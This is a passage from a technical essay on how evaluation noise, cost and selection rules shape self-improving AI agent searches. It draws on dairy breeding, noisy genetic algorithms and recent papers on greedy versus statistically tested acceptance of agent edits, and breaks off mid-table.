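How much a repeat is worth depends on how consistent the agent is. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If it equals ρ, then running each of N tasks K times gives as precise a pass rate as running

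N × K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

different tasks once each. At ρ = 0 a repeat is as good as a new task, and at ρ = 1 it is worthless.

On the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, lies between about 0.5 and 0.8. Each agent attempts the 89 tasks at least five times, which gives at least 445 runs. At ρ = 0.65, 445 runs provide only as much information as one run on each of 124 separate tasks. Error bars that treat all 445 as independent are about half as wide as they should be. With correct error bars, 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent agents in the ranking are too close to tell apart.

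When two agents share the same tasks, much of the difference in difficulty cancels, and repeats become more useful. Miller's formula for this case is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/δ²,

where n is the number of different tasks and K the number of times each agent runs each of them. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each agent's result on one task varies between runs, and repeats shrink them. The term ω² measures how much the variant's advantage varies from task to task. Repeats leave it as it is, and only more tasks reduce its effect.

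An edit that fixes one cause of failure might raise the pass rate by 50 points on a tenth of tasks and do nothing for the rest, so the average gain is again 5 points. Then ω² = 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. If σ₁² + σ₂² is 0.175, the total is the same as before, and 620 different tasks run once by each agent are still enough. On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, however, each agent would have to run every task 30 times, for a total of 2,670 pairs of runs. An edit that helped every task by the same 5 points would need only seven runs per task, or 623 pairs. Seven would also be enough to measure the first edit's average gain on those 89 tasks alone.

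Wang's measurements suggest that repeating runs often works well. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also running each question many times lowers it to between 2 and 4. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from the models' randomness.

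A parent and a lightly edited variant share a model, so they should be similar too. But Self-Harness aims each edit at one cause of failure, and such an edit may help a few tasks a lot. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed the limits on Terminal-Bench, where most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that had kept running out of time. Repeating a small benchmark more times is therefore a poor substitute for testing such edits on more tasks.

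Setting the temperature to zero would not be a substitute for repeated runs, even if it made agents behave identically every time. Miller gives an example in which the true pass rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each question becomes a certain pass or a certain failure. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions. The total variation for a single run of each question stays the same, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

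### Comparing whole searches

Comparing two search methods takes still more runs, because the same method ends with a different variant each time. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, ran 1,030 complete searches with seven methods, repeating each method at least eight times on a given model and benchmark, and then tested the resulting variants in over two million task runs. On Terminal-Bench, if a method was run once and its final variant tested once, the score typically had a standard deviation of about 4 points, including both test noise and differences between searches.

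They also collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, but only six of the results averaged more than one search. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 searches per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine led two of its simplified versions by about 10 points. If single searches on SWE-bench vary as much as those on Terminal-Bench, even that lead is a little under two standard errors.

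Testing the final variants more times may do little to help detect a real improvement. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models rewrote their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in 27 separate lineages. The gain had a standard deviation of 12 points across lineages, compared with only 4 points across repeated tests of one unchanged scaffold. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect an average gain of about 6.5 points or more. If every scaffold's scores vary as little as those of the retested one, unlimited repeats would lower that threshold only to about 5.9 points. Detecting an average gain of 3 points would take 126 lineages.

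## How cost and noise together set the effective generation time

Confirming one 5-point gain takes about 620 pairs of task runs. At SIFT's three minutes per run, doing them one at a time takes 62 hours, long enough to write more than 300 further edits. With less testing, an agent could go through many more generations, but more of its choices would be wrong. Animal breeders face the same trade-off, and an agent's designer can use their standard equation to work out how many times to run each variant.

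### The breeder's equation

Pryce and Daetwyler (2011), in *Designing dairy cattle breeding schemes under genomic selection*, give the equation for the genetic gain per year. With T for the length of a generation, it is

gain = i × r × σ / T.

The selection intensity i is how far the average score of the chosen candidates is above the average score of all candidates, in standard deviations. Keeping the best of ten gives an i of about 1.54, and keeping the best of 100 gives 2.51. The selection accuracy r is the correlation between measured scores and true quality, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates.

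Suppose an agent writes ten variants whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With a perfect test, keeping the best one gains 1.54 × 1 × 5 = 7.7 points on average. With a test whose accuracy is r = 0.5, it gains 3.85 points. But if the less accurate test also halves the length of a generation, the gain per hour is the same.

More testing raises both r and T. *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* (Berry, Bermingham and colleagues, 2011) shows that a bull's rating becomes more accurate as more of his daughters have records, but only slowly for traits with low heritability, where little of the variation between animals comes from their genes. The heritability of mastitis, an udder infection, is about 5% in Irish Holstein-Friesian cows. If the ten variants pass about 40% of tasks, the equivalent figure for them is only 1%, which is the share of variation in single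 pass-or-fail results that comes from true differences between them.

### The best number of task runs

Let c be the time needed to write a variant, t the time for one task run, and n the number of runs each variant gets. If everything happens one step after another, the time per variant is

T = c + nt.

A generation of ten variants takes ten times as long, but that doesn't change which n is best.

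The true pass rates have variance σ², and the noise in an average of n runs has variance v/n, where v is the noise variance of a single run. The correlation between measured and true scores is therefore

r = σ/√(σ² + v/n) = √(n/(n + λ)), with λ = v/σ².

So λ is the noise variance of one run divided by the true variance between variants. With i and σ fixed, the fastest progress comes from the n that makes r/T largest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

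λ/(2n(n + λ)) = t/(c + nt),

which rearranges to 2n² + λn − λc/t = 0. The positive solution is

n = [−λ + √(λ² + 8λc/t)]/4.

If we treat processor time as clock time, SIFT's costs give c = 11 minutes and t = 3 minutes. For a pass rate of 40%, v is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With σ at 5 percentage points, λ is 0.24/0.05² = 96. The formula gives n = 3.4, so each variant should get only about three task runs.

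| Task runs per variant | Selection accuracy r | Minutes per variant | Gain per hour, compared with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 14 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 41 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 71 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.59 | 161 | 42% |
| 200 | 0.82 | 611 | 15% |

Three runs give very little information about any one variant, but they finish so quickly that the search improves scores 2.4 times as fast as it would with 50 runs. With three runs per variant, a generation of ten variants takes 3.3 hours and gains 1.3 points on average, so a 5-point gain takes about 12 hours. With 50 runs per variant, a generation takes 27 hours and gains 4.5 points, so the same gain takes about 30 hours.

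The value of σ is a guess, but it hardly affects the best n, which is 3.6 if σ is 2 points and 2.9 if σ is 10 points. As noise grows, the best n approaches c/t, here 3.7, but never exceeds it. Under the model's assumptions, then, a search should never spend longer testing a variant than writing it. The 620 pairs are for someone who wants to be confident about one particular edit. A search needs far fewer per variant because it can tolerate many wrong choices as long as the right ones outweigh them.

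Light testing shortens the effective generation time by a larger factor than it raises the gain per hour. If the average edit leaves the pass rate unchanged, the best scorer of ten is truly better than its parent about 61% of the time after three runs and 85% after 50. Real improvements then arrive every 5.5 hours with light testing and every 32 hours with heavy testing, nearly a sixfold difference. The pass rate climbs only 2.4 times as fast because light testing also lets through more variants that are worse than their parents. Effective generation time is therefore best read together with the average gain per generation.

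### When more testing pays

The calculation assumes that runs happen one at a time, that i and σ stay constant, that the population is large, and that a false adoption does no harm beyond its effect on the pass rate. Changing these assumptions can greatly increase the best number of runs.

Running tests in parallel reduces the effective clock time per run. If ten variants share 50 machines, each variant can have five runs going at once, which in effect divides t by five and raises the best n from 3 to about 14. With ten runs at once for each variant, the best n is about 24. If every run can happen at the same time, money is the only reason to limit testing.

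The best number of test tasks per variant, n, is very different when the goal is to save money rather than time. In SIFT, an edit costs as much as one task run, so c/t is 1 and the best n is also about 1. Testing every variant on 50 tasks yields less than a quarter as much progress per dollar. A group with many machines and little money therefore has to choose between saving time and saving money.

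The average effect of an edit matters more than either. In cattle, a calf's genetic merit is on average about midway between its parents', so a herd mostly stays the same even if the breeder selects poorly. Edits to a working agent may well do harm on average, because there are more ways to damage a program than to improve it. If the average edit changes the pass rate by m points, the gain per generation becomes m + i × r × σ. When m is negative, selection has to make up that loss before the agent improves. In the next table, the best scorer of ten always replaces its parent, and the costs and noise are the same as before.

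| Average effect of an edit | Best number of runs | Gain per hour with that number | With 3 runs | With 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0.40 points | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| −1 point | 11 | 0.20 points | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| −2 points | 27 | 0.10 points | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| −3 points | 53 | 0.06 points | −0.50 | 0.06 |

If the average edit lowers the score by 2 points, an agent that gives each variant three runs gets steadily worse. If the average drop is 3 points, the 50-task test that several groups use is about the right size. Researchers can estimate the average effect of an edit from a search's existing records by subtracting the average score of the parents from the average score of all their new variants. This requires no extra runs and would be a better basis for choosing the test size than convention.

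Some edits break the agent altogether, as about half did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. Adopting a broken variant could end a lineage, which is far worse than its pass rate alone would suggest. A short check, such as the four easy tasks used in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, removes most of this danger, but it adds to the time needed to get a working variant. If half of all variants break, and each takes 11 minutes to write and 12 to check, a working variant takes 46 minutes on average before its real test begins. Putting 46 in place of 11 in the formula raises the best n to about 12, because it makes sense to test a variant more carefully when it took longer to get.

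A single lineage also needs more runs per variant. Suppose an agent writes one variant at a time, runs it and its parent on the same tasks, and keeps it if it passes more of them. As before, assume that their results differ on about a fifth of tasks and that the average edit lowers the score by 2 points. With fewer than about a dozen pairs of runs per variant, the agent gets worse over time. It improves fastest with about 40 pairs, or 80 runs. If it instead wrote ten variants at a time and kept the best, 13 runs of each on shared tasks would be enough, and it would improve more than twice as fast per hour. The single lineage spends half its runs retesting the parent and has only one new variant to choose from each time.

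The time saved by light testing is better used for more generations than for larger ones. The 27 hours needed to test ten variants with 50 runs each are enough to test 80 variants with three runs each. If all 80 belong to one generation, i rises from 1.54 to 2.43, but the low accuracy limits the gain to 2.1 points, less than half the gain from the ten well-tested variants. Splitting the 80 into eight generations of ten raises the total gain to 10.7 points. Light testing is therefore worthwhile only if small gains keep adding up across generations. If an agent needs one particular repair and would gain little from anything else, it is better to test the candidates thoroughly.

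### What noisy evolutionary algorithms show

The same question arises with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combine and mutate the better ones. In *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) studied whether to spend effort on scoring each candidate accurately or on scoring more candidates. They showed that less accurate scoring can make a search more efficient, and supported this with a case study in aligning digital images.

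Yu, Goldberg and Sastry (2003), in *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*, worked out how much of each candidate to score on a simple task. Each candidate is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and its quality is the number of ones. The algorithm estimates that number from only n of the 100 positions, much as an agent search tests a variant on a few tasks from a larger benchmark.

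Yu and colleagues found that, for a large, fixed population, the best n is the fixed cost of handling a candidate divided by the cost of looking at one position. This ratio, c/t, is also the limit that the breeder's equation gives when noise is large. The two results agree because the number of generations needed in their model is proportional to 1/r, so minimising the total time is the same as maximising r/T. When they tested a population of 500 with a fixed cost 20 times that of looking at one position, the fastest runs used an n close to the predicted 20.

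An earlier formula by Miller and Goldberg (1996) gives a larger n. As Yu and colleagues quote it, the best n is √(λc/t), which is about 19 with SIFT's costs and the same λ of 96. This n maximises r²/T instead of r/T, so it gives accuracy more weight. The extra weight would make sense if noise makes a search need both more generations and more candidates in each generation.

Noisy scores do require more candidates, because in a small population a few unlucky scores can permanently eliminate a good feature. Yu and colleagues repeated their analysis with two standard rules that set population size according to the noise. Looking at all 100 positions was best under one rule, while under the other the choice of n changed the total time by only 1%. They concluded that rough scoring saves time only when the population is already larger than it needs to be. Both calculations leave out the fixed overhead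 of each candidate, and including it would favour careful scoring even more.

Rattray and Shapiro (1998), in *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*, reached a related result for selection in which a candidate's expected number of offspring rises exponentially with its score. Noise has no effect in an infinite population, because on average it multiplies every candidate's expected offspring by the same factor. It does matter in a finite population, but under some conditions a large enough increase in population size can remove its effect. They used this result to calculate how many examples each candidate should be scored on.

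Agent searches use populations much smaller than 500. The SIFT and Darwin Gödel Machine searches made 20 to 80 variants in total, spread over many generations. For searches this small, three runs per variant is probably too few even if the average edit is harmless, and Miller and Goldberg's 19 may be closer to the right number.

The theory for single lineages also supports more testing, but only up to a point. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) analysed an algorithm that keeps one solution, makes one mutated copy at a time and scores each several times. They proved that on one standard problem, more scoring can cut the running time from exponential to polynomial, but with still more scoring it becomes exponential again. A polynomial running time often stays manageable as problems grow, while an exponential one grows so fast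 that even moderately sized problems become impractical to solve.

The right amount of repeat testing also depends on how hard the problem is. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) gives exact calculations for an algorithm that flips one position of a string at a time and keeps the change if the new string scores at least as well. On strings of up to 10 positions, scoring everything once is best. On longer strings, the best number of repeats rises with length, probably because a long string that is nearly perfect has very few wrong positions left, so almost every change is harmful and too few repeats let too many of those changes through. An agent may face the same problem as it improves and useful edits become rarer. It would then need more testing per edit as the search continues, even if its tasks stay the same.

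*Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) reports the same pattern for a related algorithm, which benefited from repeated evaluations on strings of 50 to 1,000 positions but not on strings of 10. The algorithm also stores the current solution's past scores and uses their average, so each comparison needs fewer new evaluations. Agent searches that compare each variant with a stored score save runs in the same way.

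Repeats also reduce the risk of rare, severe failures. In *Noisy Optimization* (2014), an algorithm with two parents and four offspring searched for the lowest point of a noisy function with 15 variables. Twelve repeats gave the best median result, but the best average result took 20, because with fewer repeats a few searches went badly wrong. Someone who can run only one search, for $22,000, has good reason to use more repeats than the typical search needs.

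Making more offspring can sometimes overcome noise when repeated scoring doesn't. Qian and colleagues constructed problems on which no fixed number of repeats works well, but keeping several parents or making several offspring from one parent does. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) reports a similar finding. The algorithms in that study keep only one parent and score it again in every round, so one extreme score can't influence the search for long.

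Apart from the case study on aligning images, these results come from theory and artificial problems, in which researchers know the true quality of every candidate and mutations are simple random changes. A language model bases its edits partly on what went wrong, so the numbers don't carry over to agents. The effects of population size and the share of harmful changes probably do carry over, because they follow from the arithmetic of selection.

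### Dairy cattle

Dairy breeding provides measurements of what happens when a fast test replaces a slow one. A bull gives no milk, so for decades breeders judged bulls by their daughters. *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) sets out the Canadian timetable. A bull calf is born nine months after a chosen cow conceives. When he is one year old, breeders mate him with 500 to 800 cows to get about 100 daughters with records. The daughters have to be born, grow up, have calves and give milk for most of a year. By then, 64 months have passed since the bull's conception.

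The test cost about 50,000 Canadian dollars per bull. Of roughly 500 bulls tested each year, only about 20 went on to father large numbers of calves, so finding each of those bulls cost about 1.25 million dollars.

The 100 daughters grow up at the same time, like task runs on 100 machines. Testing a bull on three daughters instead would have saved money but almost no time, because even one daughter takes 43 months from the mating that conceives her to the end of her first milking period. Breeders could shorten the generation only by choosing bulls before the test had finished or by replacing the test with something quicker.

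The long wait shows in the ages of the animals breeders used. Van Tassell and Van Vleck found that, among American Holsteins born up to 1981, the fathers of breeding bulls averaged 10.2 years old when their sons were born, and 11.0 in the last five years of the data. *Ecuadorian Holstein-Friesian cattle paternal lineages* reports that in Ecuador this age rose from 6.1 years in 1950–1969 to 8.8 in 1970–1989, when artificial insemination came into use. Testing was probably not the only cause, because frozen semen also lets breeders keep using a bull for as long as they like.

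Genomic selection replaced the wait with a prediction. Breeders read thousands of DNA markers in animals whose performance they already know, and estimate how much each stretch of DNA adds to a trait such as milk yield. They can then rate a newborn calf by adding up the estimates for the DNA it inherited. Schaeffer used the breeder's equation to compare the two methods, applying it separately to each of the four groups of parents that a breeder selects.

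| Parents selected | Selection intensity i | Accuracy r, daughter test → DNA | Generation in years, daughter test → DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 → 0.75 | 10 → 1 |
| Fathers of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 6 → 1 |
| Mothers of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 5 → 1 |
| Mothers of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 3 → 3 |

Schaeffer calculated the yearly gain by dividing the sum of i × r for the four groups by the sum of their generation lengths. The daughter test gives 4.68/24 = 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year, and DNA gives 4.55/6 = 0.758. Using DNA lowers the total of i × r by only 3% but cuts the total generation length by three-quarters.

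These figures come from a draft and were too optimistic. A bull that mates at age one is 1.75 years old when his calves are born. Pryce and Daetwyler report that Schaeffer used 1.75 years for the male groups in his published calculation, and found that genetic gain would rise 2.17-fold and the cost of proving bulls would fall by 92%.

The outcome was close to that. American breeders received the first official genomic ratings in January 2009. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the rate of genetic gain then doubled, mainly because the generation interval halved. Net merit, an index of a cow's expected lifetime profit, rose by $40 a year among Holstein bulls on the market in 2005–2009 and has risen by $85 a year since 2011. Some of this increase may have causes other than DNA testing, since the yearly gain had already tripled from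 $13 in the five years before 2005 to $40 in 2005–2009.

A shorter generation doesn't always bring a proportional gain. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared three French cattle breeds before and after the switch to genomic selection. The generation interval fell by a factor of 1.7 in Montbéliarde, 1.9 in Normande and 2 in Holstein, while the yearly gain rose by 50%, 71% and 33%. The gain per generation must therefore have fallen by about a tenth in the first two breeds and a third in Holsteins. Lower accuracy may explain part of this, though the breeders may also have changed what they selected for.

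Cheaper tests can also raise selection intensity, which the calculation for agents held constant. *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment* lists this as a second major advantage of genomic selection, after shorter generations. The daughter test was so slow and expensive that breeders could try only a limited number of young bulls, but a DNA test lets them consider many more.

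However, faster selection can use up σ. Pryce and Daetwyler found that in simulated schemes that relied entirely on young bulls, inbreeding rose by 0.18% to 0.70% a year, compared with 0.10% to 0.20% in schemes that used DNA to choose which bulls to test and then waited for their daughters. Inbreeding makes the animals more alike, which leaves less variation for later selection. A search that takes every new agent from the latest winner could lose variation in the same way.

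Breeders have now removed most of the testing time they can. *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (Cole, 2025) describes generation intervals as close to their biological limits, which depend on how soon cattle can reproduce. In the model, nt has nearly vanished and c remains. But farms still have to record how their cows perform, because each generation reshuffles the DNA and weakens the link between the markers and the genes that matter. Without new measurements, the predictions lose accuracy.

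## What happens when a lucky score decides

Researchers usually report the score of the best variant their search found. That score is usually too high, because the variant with the highest of many noisy scores is likely to have been lucky, even if it is also good. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

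Suppose an agent writes 50 variants, each with a true pass rate of 40%, and tests each on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant scores about 2.25 × 6.9 ≈ 16 points too high. The agent would record a rise from 40% to 56%, although nothing has improved. Testing each variant on 200 tasks would halve this overestimate to about 8 points.

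If the variants do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. On average the real part is r², the square of the selection accuracy, so the winner's score exceeds its true pass rate by

(1 − r²) × i × s,

where i is the selection intensity from the breeder's equation and s is the standard deviation of the measured scores. With true pass rates that vary by 5 points and 50 tasks per variant, r² is 0.34 and s is 8.5 points. The best of 50 then leads the average by 19 points, of which between 6 and 7 are real.

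Scores are far less trustworthy when each variant is run only a few times. After three runs each, the best of ten variants scores more than 40 points above the average, but only 1.3 of those points reflect a real advantage. Such a search can still improve the variants, as the breeder's equation shows, but nobody could tell from its log by how much.

### Searches that lost to a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues showed how much this matters for scaffolds in an experiment with a school mathematics competition. They compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve with a much simpler method, which asks a language model for 50 separate scaffolds and keeps the one that scores highest. The searches scored scaffolds on the competition's 30 questions from 2024, three times each. The final test used the 30 questions from 2025.

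Accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two years for every search method. The 2025 questions may be harder, so the fall alone proves little. But the researchers also tried a majority vote, a scaffold that no search had selected. It takes a few lines of code, and it asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 5 points, and on the 2025 questions it beat every scaffold that the searches had found, even though a search of this size can cost hundreds of dollars.

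When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen scaffolds ten times per question, the 2024 scores fell too. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from the simple method in 49% of comparisons, so there was no sign that the more elaborate search had helped.

They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions per question. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with the usual three repetitions, so the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high. This is roughly the part of the fall that harder questions don't explain. However, the estimate comes from the majority-vote scaffold, and other scaffolds may be noisier.

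Sixty repetitions would cost 20 times as much as three, so the researchers gave every scaffold a small test and then retested only the top scorers with more repetitions. If the retest covers the top fifth, this approach costs about half as much as giving every scaffold the larger test.

They also changed how they compared the finalists. If one scaffold always scores 20% and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time, the second has the higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses. They therefore chose the scaffold with the highest "probability of dominance", the chance that one of its runs beats a run from each rival. This favours consistency, which is a better fit for someone who will use a scaffold once than for someone who will use it a thousand times.

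With both changes, the simple method found a scaffold that beat all those chosen by the usual test. Better testing had fixed the selection problem, but the scaffold still performed only about as well as a majority vote of ten, which needs no search.

### Keeping whatever scores higher

A self-modifying agent chooses a winner in every round and makes it the next parent, whereas a search for a scaffold can wait until the end to choose. The agent therefore has many chances to be misled by a lucky score. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) studied the simplest rule for choosing, greedy acceptance, which adopts any variant that scores higher than the current version.

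The agents were small Qwen2.5 models that answered school arithmetic problems. In each round, a second model proposed one change to their prompt. The rule for adopting a change always used the same 40 problems. Shawn checked each adopted change on 120 other problems.

In one experiment, the agents answered with the usual randomness and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false adoptions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points over the run, while the largest was unharmed. Three statistical tests each adopted fewer than one change per run. A check on 120 problems can misjudge small effects, so the exact share of false adoptions is uncertain, but such errors can't explain the gap between 13 or more adoptions and fewer than one.

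Shawn also planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, whose removal would bring a large improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance adopted three changes per run, 30% of them false, and gained 54 points on average. PACE, Shawn's own test, adopted only the removal and gained 74 points. Most of the gap came from a few greedy runs that went badly wrong, and with only five runs per rule, the difference in averages may be due to chance. Gains were much more consistent under PACE, with a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 30 under greedy acceptance.

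### A test that can stop at any time

PACE is an anytime-valid test, which means its error limit holds no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. The error limit of an ordinary significance test doesn't hold under these conditions. If an agent uses one at the 5% level, checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks significant, it will adopt far more than 5% of useless variants.

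The test works like a series of bets on the variant:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Run the parent and the variant on the same task. If both pass or both fail, go on to the next task.
3. If only the variant passes, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the parent passes, halve it.
4. Adopt the variant as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the parent.

Eight wins in a row raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough. After one loss the variant needs ten wins.

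The threshold of 20 sets the error limit. If a variant is no better than its parent, each bet is fair at best, so the average stake over many repetitions of the test cannot rise above 1. If a share q of such variants reached 20 and stopped there, they would contribute 20q to the average, so q can be at most 1/20, or 5%.

This limit applies to each variant separately. An agent that tests 100 useless variants may still adopt up to five of them. The limit also assumes the agent picks the variant before seeing its results on the test tasks. If it scores four variants, picks the best and then tests it on the same scores, the chance of a false adoption can rise to about 20%, because any of the four could have scored well by luck. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a test meant to limit the error over a whole run of edits to a scaffold. The paper leaves open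 whether the limit still holds when the agent adapts its proposals to the test.

PACE saves runs only when it adopts a variant, since it runs rejected variants on all their tasks. Most variants should be rejected, so a test that can also reject early saves more. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, which evaluates a whole batch of variants at once. All of them attempt the tasks in the same random order, so the parent has to run only once on each task. The test can stop by concluding either that a particular variant is better or that none is. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the results, and bets only on the difference between the predicted and actual results. A poor prediction requires extra runs but does not raise the error limit.

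In six recorded searches in which a Qwen model rewrote its own prompt, this test decided every round using 19.4% of the scores on average, and its verdicts always matched the full table of scores. With the same amount of testing, a search could complete three times as many rounds as one that ran every variant on every task. But the full table has only one run per variant and task. If a variant's runs happened to go well, the table overstates how good the variant is, and the test will confirm a lucky winner.

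### Lucky parents

If statistical tests prevent so many false adoptions, agents that use them should end up better. Hu and Tang (2026) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, writing down their hypotheses before the first run. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The tasks were school arithmetic, sorting questions into 50 types, and sorting bank customers' messages into 77. Each run reused the same 16, 64 or 256 items to choose between rewrites, and the researchers measured accuracy on 600 other items.

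After 20 rounds of greedy acceptance with 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above real accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in separate runs where the researchers checked every rewrite, only 4% to 39% of later ones did.

Stricter rules did not help, though. With 16 items, a paired test at the 5% level left the smaller model 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance on question sorting and the larger one 12.3 points behind. A rule that chose a winner on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind on average, a difference that chance could explain. The main study did not test PACE, and 16 items would rarely be enough for it, because a variant needs at least eight more wins than losses to be accepted.

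The result is puzzling because stricter rules did better when Hu and Tang examined single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by about half a point, while a threshold set from pilot runs avoided the loss. A possible explanation is what they call lock-in, where a variant becomes the parent through a lucky score that later variants then have to beat.

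The variant that scored 56% on 50 tasks had a true pass rate of 40%. Once it becomes the parent, a new variant must pass more than 28 of the 50 tasks to replace it. A variant with a true pass rate of 50% would be a large improvement, but it has only a 16% chance of doing so. The chance would be 90% if the parent had scored its true rate of 40%. The parent's lucky score keeps out good variants as well as harmful ones. A false adoption can therefore delay the next real improvement even if it does no direct harm. Running the parent again beside each new variant removes the luck from its earlier runs.

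The evidence fits this account without proving it. With 16 items, changes adopted over an already selected parent were overstated by 5.2 points on average, while a model without lock-in gives 9.7. In a small side experiment, the researchers drew new items every round so that a parent could not keep its lucky score. The search adopted 33 changes instead of 16 but gained only 14.4 points instead of 21.3, though there were only three runs of each kind. Later variants may also share some of the parent's luck, for example when the chosen items suit them all, which would weaken the threshold.

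Lock-in may also explain why Hu and Tang did not see the harm from greedy acceptance that Shawn reported. They scored each instruction once and stored the result. Hamm and Zhang (2026) show in *TAME* that if an agent stores its scores on a fixed set of tasks and rejects ties, its stored score can only rise, so it cannot return to a version it has replaced. If every comparison uses new runs, two nearly equal versions can keep replacing each other. Hamm and Zhang prove that requiring a gain larger than the possible measurement error prevents this, though the agent then adopts fewer new versions.

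The average can also rise while scores on one kind of task fall. To prevent this, some systems reject variants that do much worse than the current version in any category. But if each new version can score 2 points lower in a category than the last, that category can fall 20 points over ten adoptions. Hamm and Zhang instead compare each category with its starting level or with the best level it has reached. In 30 runs of prompt editing with no check on categories, 13 lost a category at some point while the average rose. None did with either of their checks.

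A search with misleading scores can still find good variants. Hu and Tang also measured GEPA, a prompt optimiser that evolves instructions by having a model reflect on failures. With 16 items, the reported gain on question sorting was 38.8 points, and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items and the same number of task runs, the reported gain was much closer to the real one, which was still about 19 points. GEPA could try many more rewrites in those runs with the smaller set. When it started from an instruction it had already improved, the reported gain with 16 items was 25 points and the real gain was 1.6.

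To measure an agent's real gain, someone can run its first and current versions on tasks the search never used. In Hu and Tang's runs, using 64 such tasks removed the bias on average and took only 128 extra task runs. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, which is as much as many searches gain.

### Good variants that strict tests reject

A test that rarely accepts a useless variant may also reject many good ones. Shawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by 18 points. Agents using PACE gained 14 points on average and made no false adoptions. Agents using greedy acceptance gained the full 18, but 17% of their adoptions were false.

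Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measured the loss more directly by retesting the variants their rule had rejected. They had GPT-5.4-mini solve problems from DS-1000, a data-science programming benchmark, and generated 288 modified scaffolds in three ways. Each variant attempted 48 tasks. To pass, it had to show with high confidence that newly solved tasks added at least 5 points to the pass rate, and that it had lost no more than half of the tasks the current agent could already solve.

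Only two of the 288 passed. The researchers then ran the current agent and every working variant three times on each of 56 other tasks, where 95 variants appeared to meet similar targets. Some of those 95 were surely lucky, since the researchers made no allowance for chance in this count. But at least one rejected variant was much better than the current agent, passing 89 of 168 runs to the current agent's 56. On the original 48 tasks, it had solved seven that the current agent had failed, a contribution of 14.6 points. Under the rule, the researchers could be confident of only 3.8 points, so they rejected the variant.

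This problem grows as an agent improves. If u is the gap between its average score and a perfect one, no variant can gain more than u. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm a gain grows at least in proportion to 1/u. Their own method is sure to have enough runs if the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly with 1/u², so the total grows roughly with 1/u⁴. When the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, the minimum number of runs rises tenfold, and the number sufficient for their method rises about 10,000-fold.

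To see how the two kinds of error affect the pace of improvement, suppose one edit in ten raises the pass rate by 5 points and the other nine each lower it by 2. Costs are the same as in the earlier examples, and the variant and its parent again get different results on about a fifth of their shared tasks.

| Rule | Pairs of runs per variant | Real gains adopted | False share of adoptions | Time between real improvements | Change in pass rate per 100 hours |
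|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 50 | 74% | 79% | 3 days | −3.9 points |
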